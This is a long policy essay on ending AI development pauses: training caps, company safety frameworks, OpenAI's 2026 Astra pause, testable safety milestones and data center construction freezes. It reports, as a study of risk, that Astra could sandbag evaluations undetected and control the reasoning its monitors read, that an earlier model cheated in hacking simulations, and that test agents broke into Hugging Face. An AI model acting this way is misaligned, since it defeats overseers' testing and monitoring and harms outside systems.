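Unlike many data center freezes, none of these caps or treaties would end merely because someone finished a study or a legislature passed a law. *A Narrow Path*, an older plan for preventing extinction from AI, still includes a time period, aiming for a response that would hold for at least 20 years.

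### Why a training cap suits a safety condition

A training cap applies to the activity people think is dangerous. An official who issues building permits knows about land, water and power lines, and has to decide years before the data center runs its most capable models. If a county approves a site in 2027 and it opens in 2029, by 2032 it may be training models that nobody could have assessed at the time of approval. A legislature can still attach a safety condition to construction, as the federal bill of 2026 does, but the condition would also delay buildings that nobody meant to use for training.

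A cap can also move in steps. Regulators could start at 10²⁴ FLOP and triple the limit each time the newest models pass a set of safety tests. A training run the size of Grok 4's would become legal at the sixth increase, so regulators would have six chances to stop. If the tests after the third increase went badly, they could keep the limit where it was or lower it again. They can't do that with a finished data center. Its owner may have a legal right to run it, and its chips would stay in place even if regulators later refused to issue permits.

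The steps would be less even than they look. A single tripling of compute might give a new model a dangerous ability. If training methods also became three times as efficient in a year, developers would gain the equivalent of an extra step without approval. Still, unlike a decision on a building permit, a cap lets regulators gather evidence from smaller models before they allow larger ones.

### A decision-maker without a milestone

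Few of the proposals use this advantage. The MIRI agreement and the Compute Pause Button both have adjustable limits, but neither specifies what a model or a research field must achieve before the limit goes up. The 2025 statement and the earlier halt describe the goal but not how to tell when the world has reached it. Only the risk ceiling has a number, and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

New York's construction freezes have much more definite endings. A developer could check in an afternoon whether the state had finished the study that Executive Order 62 requires, or the rules that Senate Bill 9144 called for. That is because these conditions depend on paperwork, while the AI safety proposals are meant to tie the end of a restriction to whether something dangerous has become safe.

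There is a good case for leaving the milestone open. If drafters had written a test in 2023, they would probably have based it on chatbots, and it might be of little use for assessing AI that can do its own research. Developers could also train models to pass a published test without making them any safer. Arms control treaties often leave technical details to later agreements for similar reasons.

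The danger is that a decision-maker without a milestone can decide for any reason. Even the loosely worded condition in Texas left the governor's office a choice of dates. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could raise the limit tenfold because both wanted faster economic growth, without breaking any rule, even if alignment research had made no progress. And if alignment were solved, a country that benefited from the ban could keep it in place by withholding its consent.

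The public might also find it hard to tell why the limit had changed, because the technical body would keep its detailed test results secret unless its head thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Some secrecy is sensible, because test results can reveal how to misuse a model. But the agreement could require the council to publish its reasons before any increase and to address each of the drafters' suggested conditions, such as the alignment field's record and the controls on misuse. This requirement would not set a milestone for raising the limit, but two governments that wanted to raise it for economic reasons would have to explain in public why they thought doing so was safe.

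## Company promises to halt, and whether safety can be tested

Some AI companies have written safety conditions for themselves, and in August 2026 OpenAI acted on one. It held back part of its training after deciding that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It released Astra four weeks later, after judging for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

### How a conditional halt works

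A company's safety framework is a published policy on catastrophic risks from its models. A conditional halt in such a framework has four parts: a capability threshold, meaning something dangerous that a model might become able to do; a test for whether a model has reached it; required safeguards for models that reach it, such as protection against theft; and a rule about what stops if the safeguards aren't ready and what allows work to resume.

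OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

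At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this condition could allow a written plan to end the halt, because it requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards but not to prove that they work. The framework's introduction is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Like the Texas governor's letter, the framework describes its release condition in two ways, one much easier to meet than the other. Neither passage specifies how much risk would be acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, also points out that the responses to Critical thresholds are not yet specified.

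OpenAI makes the decision internally. A group of its safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees these decisions.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The pause had two causes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules.

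Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models. The company was still holding its largest planned run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released Astra two days later.

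OpenAI did delay, and its engineers used the time to isolate risky software from the internet and extend automated monitoring, which now takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also acted while it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

But smaller-scale development continued, and OpenAI designed the safeguards, tested them and judged the results. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed hacking requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with twenty tries would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). The true risk should be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has filters and monitors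 behind the refusals. The framework has no figure to compare with 91.5 percent, so it is still hard to say whether that rate is enough.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to the company's change log, the October 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

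Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and explains the change. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

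Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. A model meets that description if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Only the first condition concerns safety. If Anthropic pauses in March and a rival announces a comparable model in May, the pause can end without any improvement in Anthropic's safeguards.

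If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay until it matches their precautions. This doesn't cover the case of a careless rival close behind, which is probably what worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

A single company's pause may do little good if the others continue. But every company can give that reason for not stopping, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

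The threshold has also changed. Under the July text, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Grading the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary), and wording such as "may consider" earned less than "will". The team works at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The grades apply to the documents, so a company could score well and then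 break its promises.

Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18. One criterion asked whether a company would put development on hold until its controls were sufficient. Nobody scored above 50 percent:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent.
- Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 25 percent.
- Google DeepMind and Naver scored 10 percent, and Cohere scored 0.

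Even the best of these rules have large gaps. OpenAI's doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, and even that allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

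Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, but Stelling and colleagues found version 3.0 of its framework vaguer than version 2.0. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also allows the company to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function".

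| Company and text | When the strongest rule applies | What lets work resume or continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches a Critical threshold | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model can automate AI research, and Anthropic leads or its rivals are all careful | A strong safety argument, the loss of its lead, or matching its rivals' precautions | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
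| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | No firm rule for halting | An unnamed governance body |

Readers can learn almost nothing about a company's promise to halt from its overall grade, because the halting criterion makes up only 3.25 percent of the total (20 percent of 65 percent of 25 percent). If the 2026 revision had cut Anthropic's halting score from 50 to 0, the company's overall grade would have fallen by less than two points, putting it just behind OpenAI.

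The study also found that no company had proved its safeguards would meet its own thresholds. Companies scored 25 percent at best for proof that their measures against misuse were adequate.

### Capability tests as a milestone

A law modeled on these frameworks would need a safety milestone that people outside the company could check. The simplest is a test that a model has to fail. For example, a government institute could give each new model a set of hacking tasks and allow further development only if the model solved none of them.

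This works while models are weak. But Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and its successors are unlikely to do worse. If a pause could end only when advanced models can't hack, it might never end, even if the models behaved well.

Regulators could instead test whether a model misuses the abilities it has. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation with tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra would never cheat. A model that fails 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and that failure rate would mean many failures in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

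A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing when testers told it to. It was also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that those monitors read. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, but a low score on a dangerous task still may not show what a model can do. The *Preparedness Framework* suggests assuming the highest ability a model might plausibly be hiding, which is sensible but makes the tests harder to pass.

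Tests also go out of date. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material from ExploitBench in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. A statute that named a particular test in 2026 would probably have the same problems by 2028.

### Written safety cases

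With a safety case, the developer has to argue that its system is safe, and a judge decides whether the argument is good enough. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: the model can't do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The developer can use the best evidence available at the time, so the requirement stays useful longer than a fixed test.

Much depends on who judges whether a system is safe. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this replaces hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. A regulator would be more independent but would need staff who understood the systems as well as the developers did.

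A safety case can pass wrongly if it depends on a false assumption that nobody notices. Anthropic raises the worse possibility that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to treat much of that evidence as suspect.

The opposite failure is also possible, because a skeptical reviewer can always ask the developer to rule out one more way that a model might commit sabotage, and no finite set of experiments can rule out all of them. A law would need a standard of proof, as criminal courts have, or the developer might never finish making its case.

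### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal activity. If it succeeded, nobody would have to rely on the model's answers or its behavior in tests. OpenAI already runs detectors on its models' internal activity, and Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments. These tools can flag suspicious behavior, but they can't yet certify that a model has no dangerous goals.

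A milestone here could be a blind trial. Suppose one team trains 20 models and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to give it a hidden goal. A second team, without knowing the results, then tries to identify the models with hidden goals by examining their internals. The chance of getting all 20 right by guessing is about one in a million. An independent laboratory could run the trial and publish the answers afterwards, so anyone could check whether the second team had passed.

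Passing the trial would be only limited evidence, because a goal that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, and a method that works on small models may fail on much larger ones. The trial would have to be repeated on each generation of models. A more ambitious milestone, such as a complete explanation of what a leading model does, might take so long to reach that requiring it would amount to a permanent ban.

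### Risk estimates and expert opinion

A regulator could ask outside assessors to estimate the probability of catastrophe and allow development if the estimate was below a ceiling, as in the proposal for a monthly limit of 1 percent. The companies' frameworks offer little help in setting that ceiling. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies combined severity and probability to set a tolerable level of risk.

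If developers could choose their assessors, they would have a reason to choose optimistic ones. But an honest assessor might be unable to report a very low risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the whole field misunderstands how these systems work, and that catastrophe would then be 50 percent likely. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe can't go below 2.5 percent, and more tests of the usual kind won't lower it, because her doubt is about the tests themselves.

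A test based on expert consensus does not require an exact probability. The 2025 superintelligence statement left the threshold for consensus open, but a law could set it at, say, 90 percent of qualified researchers. Those researchers could still all be wrong, and 11 percent who never changed their minds could block development forever. Barnett and Scher (2025), whose *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is the source of the "justified confidence" standard, warn that meeting it could take decades.

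According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in its review of the old policy that it had not created a consensus about how much risk particular models posed. Whether superintelligence would be safe is surely a harder question.

### Would several tests be better than one?

Suppose an unsafe system has a 10 percent chance of passing each of three checks. If the checks' errors are independent, it will pass all three only once in a thousand times. But if the checks all fail for the same reason, such as a model that detects when it is being tested, the chance of passing all three could still be close to 10 percent. Extra checks also hold back safe systems. If a safe system has a 70 percent chance of passing each check, and the errors are again independent, it will pass all three only about 34 percent of the time.

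The most workable milestone is probably a safety case that a regulator judges, with a few required results from tests that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a blind interpretability trial. The regulator could still approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one, but outsiders would have something specific to check, which the current frameworks mostly don't provide.

### Changing the rules under pressure

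A more political objection is that a company or government will weaken any safety condition once meeting it becomes expensive. The companies' record so far gives this objection considerable support. Environmental conditions have the same problem, as the early restart in Texas suggests.

xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. By July 2025, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic dropped its one-sided promise in 2026 and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. OpenAI is rewriting its framework just as its models approach or reach the critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging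 Face* (2026) reports.

Some changes are improvements. OpenAI has already added safeguards that go beyond its framework, so the new version may well be stricter. A company that learns it set a threshold badly should change it. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining its revision at length, since without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or merely given in to pressure.

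Safety conditions are also harder to check than environmental ones. If a state ends a freeze by declaring its water supply secure, residents can check the reservoir the following summer. A dangerous model might behave well for years after a government declares alignment solved, and the mistake might become obvious only when it is too late to fix.

### Assessors, published criteria and staying stopped

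The usual response is to bring in outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Anthropic requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve the reviewers and can ask for further reviews. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential. This improves on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, none of which included a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings. But while the reviewers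 can embarrass the company, they can't stop it. They have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before its board and the trust consider the report.

When a company publishes its criteria, outsiders can more easily tell if it weakens them. Because xAI's draft was public, outsiders noticed that the company had removed its thresholds. Criteria have more force when they are backed by law, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. That is about the price of 32 H100 chips, so a fine is unlikely to determine whether a company continues a major training run. A company may also be able to avoid the fine by revising its framework first.

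The strongest of these protections is to keep the halt in place by default. OpenAI already uses a default like this on a small scale. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A law could apply the same principle to large training runs, so that missing evidence, a late report or disagreement among the assessors would extend the halt.

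This would make the pressure more visible, because somebody would have to take responsibility for restarting. A halt would also be more likely to continue after the danger had passed. The default protects little if the company that wants to resume can also change it, so someone else would have to hold the power to restart.

### What the White House accord's auditors could check

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These steps put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline.

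Auditors with enough access could verify claims that the public now has to take on trust. In the Astra case, they could have checked whether the paused training had stopped, whether the new security controls were working before the large run restarted on 28 August, and whether anyone had left bad test results out of the report to OpenAI's leadership. A law with a safety condition would need such auditors, and the accord may help train them.

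Audits couldn't set the milestone for ending a freeze. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its controls, but somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that a model's risk is below that level. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the standards due in January have the same limit, a company could pass its audit even if nobody outside the company had judged whether its models were safe.

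## Does it matter that a freeze ends for reasons unrelated to safety?

New York's freeze will end when a state department finishes a study, and Nashville's ended because a date arrived. Someone who wants AI slowed until it is safe could object to such freezes as follows:

1. A freeze lasts only as long as the grounds its supporters gave for it.
2. Engineers can remove those grounds with cleaner power and cooling, or officials can by finishing a study.
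3. Neither cleaner data centers nor finished studies help anyone align AI.
4. So building can resume when AI is no safer than it was before the freeze.

This argument is only about what can happen. To show that such a freeze does nothing for safety, a critic would also have to show that it doesn't slow AI, or that nobody learns anything useful about alignment in the extra time.

### Ending too early and ending too late

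A freeze with no safety condition can go wrong in two ways. In the table, "solved" means developers can build more capable AI without catastrophe.

| | Safety is unsolved | Safety is solved |
|---|---|---|
| The freeze ends | Building resumes too early | Building resumes at a good time, by luck |
| The freeze continues | The freeze may still buy time, by luck | The freeze delays safe AI |

A freeze can also end too late, though people who worry about AI mostly think about construction resuming too early. Suppose researchers solve alignment in 2029, but a state won't issue permits until it has more gas plants, whose turbines arrive in 2031. The state would then delay safe AI by two years. Under a permanent ban such as Woodford County's, the delay would never end, although the county might still have good reasons to keep out a noisy building that uses a lot of water.

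How bad it is to wait too long depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would usually accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing.

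If the release condition has nothing to do with safety, the freeze can end at the right time only by luck. Suppose researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving alignment. A one-year freeze would then have a 10 percent chance of ending with the problem solved, and a five-year freeze about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The longer freeze is less likely to end too early, but it may continue for years after the problem is solved.

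### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is false as stated, because a freeze can end before anyone has addressed the reasons for it. Texas restarted permits before ERCOT had published its findings. Officials may also describe a freeze differently from how the document that created it does. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reported that New York's ban would last until the state worked out "consistent standards" for data centers, but the order requires only a finished study.

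A freeze can also outlast its original grounds. Amsterdam lifted one freeze and adopted another when it ran short of power again, and the incoming governor of Texas has promised a second pause. A county that stopped construction over water could renew the freeze over noise, or even over AI safety. How long a freeze lasts therefore depends more on whether those with the power to keep it want to than on why it began, which gives little assurance to anyone relying on it for safety.

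The second premise is true of most water and emissions problems. It is weaker for the grid, since some turbine makers are already taking orders for 2031. But politicians may not wait for the equipment. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that the main concern behind the bans, higher household bills, "is already being addressed" because large technology companies have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. If enough voters agree, politicians could end a freeze before anyone knows whether the pledge has kept bills down.

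The third premise is hard to dispute. People do not learn how to align a model by installing dry coolers, and in the earlier example the cleaner site ended up with 17 percent more computing power. Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if people use the time to gather data, make the industry more transparent and get legislators, companies and residents to cooperate. All of that could improve the rules for data centers without making any AI model safer.

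A freeze can do some good for safety even if it ends for reasons unrelated to safety, because alignment researchers keep working while construction is stopped. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time and that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. A year's delay might also give a legislature time to pass a law on AI models.

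Some critics of pauses reply that alignment research achieved little before 2020, when researchers had no capable general models to study. This is a better objection to a ban on large models than to a construction freeze, because during a freeze researchers could still study existing models and train new ones in existing data centers. Unfortunately, companies could also keep making their models more capable.

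### How much delay a freeze buys

Local freezes probably delay AI progress very little. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risks from AI but thinks many complaints about data centers are mistaken, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. By this estimate, a one-year state ban on data centers would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. Fifty average state bans would add up to about 10 to 21 days.

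Developers often build elsewhere during a freeze. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that they may move to a neighboring state with weaker protections if a state restricts them, which is one reason the institute wants federal action. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* expects New York's freeze to have a fairly modest direct effect on national growth, because the state wasn't a leading market for very large data centers.

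The sites that matter most for training are also hard to stop. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local block that has affected one. According to Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), opponents do best against speculative, early-stage projects that might never have gone ahead. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build.

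A national freeze would do more, although people disagree about how much. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI" and that a pause wouldn't buy time for safety. Some people who want AI slowed think the first claim is exaggerated. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium in March 2026, critics in the AI safety community argued that even a full year's freeze might delay the most capable AI by only months. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies could spend their money on better research methods or on power for when construction resumed.

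Companies can also get better results from a model they already have by using more computation, without a new training run. If a model solves a task half the time and a program can check the answer, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75 percent of the time.

The delay might also come too late. Suppose a data center takes two years to build and Congress freezes new projects throughout 2027. If the freeze exempted sites already under construction, they would still open in 2027 and 2028, and the freeze wouldn't reduce openings until 2029. If AI developers reached a dangerous level of capability in 2028, the freeze would have made almost no difference to the computing power they had by then.

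### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Extra time is useful only if people learn something from it, and it has dangers of its own. Gan's model, in the same paper that examines monthly risk ceilings, shows how these effects interact. It covers one AI lab's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

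Danger builds up in two ways:

- State hazard is the danger from a model that already exists and is in use. It accrues with every month of use, because each month gives the model more chances to do harm.
- Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with each advance, however long the advance takes.

Gan compares state hazard to the danger a mountaineer faces each day at high altitude, and step hazard to the danger of falling on each stretch of the climb. Resting halfway up postpones the remaining stretches but does not shorten them.

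Safety research reduces both dangers. In the model, the danger in a given month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the amount of safety knowledge that researchers have built up. Increasing S by 0.69 halves the danger from every later model. Adding up the monthly dangers gives a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

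Suppose the lab pauses for a year, learns nothing and restarts with the same computing power. It still has to take every step it postponed, so it faces the same step hazard as before. Meanwhile, its existing model has been in the world for another twelve months. At the start of Gan's scenario, the state hazard is about 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 0.028 to H and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 75.7 percent.

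The result changes if computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so after a year the lab restarts with four times as much. The lab then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Gan calculates that this lowers H by 0.201, much more than the 0.028 that waiting adds, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because by then the lab has a much more dangerous model while it waits.

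This surprising result depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If a lab that rushes is more likely to miss warning signs, getting through the dangerous levels quickly could make a catastrophe more likely. Gan acknowledges this possibility, which is a large part of the worry about compute overhang.

A pause helps far more if the lab uses it to learn. In the same scenario, the lab could pause at the start and spend a year using its capability research computing for safety research instead. If it then followed its original path a year late, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 15 percent.

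All these figures rest on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent, and the claim that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 percent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause and works backward to estimate that a month of safety research, at the lab's usual level, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The model is therefore not evidence that safety research works this well, because it assumes that a year of research would cut the risk to 40 percent.

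Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk were 10 percent, the pause that cuts a 75 percent risk to 40 percent would cut it to about 4 percent. Given the model's assumptions, it seems reasonable to trust the direction of its estimated effects more than their size.

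The best time for a pause is also uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, an earlier pause is better because knowledge gained early protects every later model. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start is month 9. Bostrom often favors moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing briefly before full deployment: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A freeze that starts because of a drought or an election would match either schedule only by chance.

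### Compute overhang after a construction freeze

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Gan's lab normally spends half of its computing power on capability research. If it waits a year while its computing power grows fourfold, it can then follow its original path with one eighth of the new total (½ ÷ 4). This could free three eighths of the new total for safety research or customers.

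But a lab in a hurry could keep allocating half, which would give it four times as much computing power for capability research as it had before the pause. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of that computing power, so research would go twice as fast as before.

A training halt that lets companies keep building data centers leaves all of this overhang in place. A construction freeze shrinks the overhang by limiting computing power. Suppose a freeze halves the growth rate for a year, so that computing power only doubles. A lab that waited out the year would then need a quarter of its computing power to repeat its path (½ ÷ 2), provided that normal growth resumed. If it used half instead, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast as before. If computing power didn't grow at all, the lab would need half of it to repeat its path, and its data centers would have no overhang.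 So anyone who wants a halt on training has a reason to want a construction freeze at the same time.

The overhang could still build up outside the data centers. A construction freeze doesn't stop chip factories, so companies could store chips or install them abroad while they order turbines and buy land. When the freeze ended, they might quickly open several years' worth of planned sites. *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes stopping the hardware itself, on the grounds that nobody can control the spread of data and algorithms. That would prevent a stockpile, but it would also affect everyone who needs the chips for something other than advanced AI.

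A lab could also keep training in its existing data centers during a construction freeze. Gan doesn't consider this case, but the model can be adapted to it. Without a freeze, a lab that starts with 1 unit of research effort a month and doubles its monthly effort each year does about 31.7 units of work in 18 months. If a freeze halves the growth of computing power in the first year, the lab does 14.3 units that year instead of 17.3. With fewer chips, it then needs another 9.3 months to do the rest, so it finishes in 21.3 months, a delay of 3.3 months.

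If companies have stockpiled enough chips and power to return to the original trend as soon as the freeze ends, the lab needs only another seven months and finishes one month late. This overhang cancels more than two thirds of the delay.

| Growth of computing power during a one-year freeze | Delay if normal growth resumes afterwards | Delay if computing power jumps back to its old trend |
|---|---|---|
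| Half the usual rate | 3.3 months | 1.0 month |
| None | 7.1 months | 1.8 months |

These delays are longer than the hours Narayanan gives because the freeze in the example affects everything the lab can add for a year. A real freeze that exempted projects under construction would have much less effect in its first year.

The effect on risk is also small. If growth is halved for a year with no jump afterwards, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent, using Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is. If safety research achieves nothing and full-speed risk is again 75 percent, the freeze raises the chance to about 78 percent, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level. A year's pause devoted to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 points. A construction freeze has a much smaller effect because it doesn't stop training or move computing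 power into safety research.

Even the five-point improvement may be an overestimate, because it assumes that safety research continues at its usual pace during the freeze. Alignment researchers need chips for experiments too, and a company with less computing power than it had planned for might well cut safety research first.

Growing computing power also makes international agreements harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets much of its progress by copying the leader and would have less to copy as the gap closed. But if both countries paused and kept adding chips, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it secretly restarted after one year, and in 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The longer the pause lasted, the less time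 the leader would have to notice and respond. In one example, with illustrative losses and gains, the agreement is no longer sustainable after about 19 months.

A construction freeze in both countries could slow this process by limiting how many new chips each side could use. If only the leading country stopped building, the follower could add computing power faster than the leader and catch up sooner.

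### Joining forces with data center opponents

A freeze could still help AI safety indirectly by bringing together people who later support stronger measures. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups in 49 states that oppose about 1,500 planned data centers. Few people campaign for alignment research, so some AI safety advocates would understandably like these groups as allies.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults people worried about extinction for sounding the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. Protesters who ask chief executives to pause only if everyone else does can't expect huge crowds. A ban on a nearby data center is much easier to explain, and local officials often have the power to adopt one. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents the local campaigns as the beginnings of a diverse, nonpartisan movement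 that the left has long wanted.

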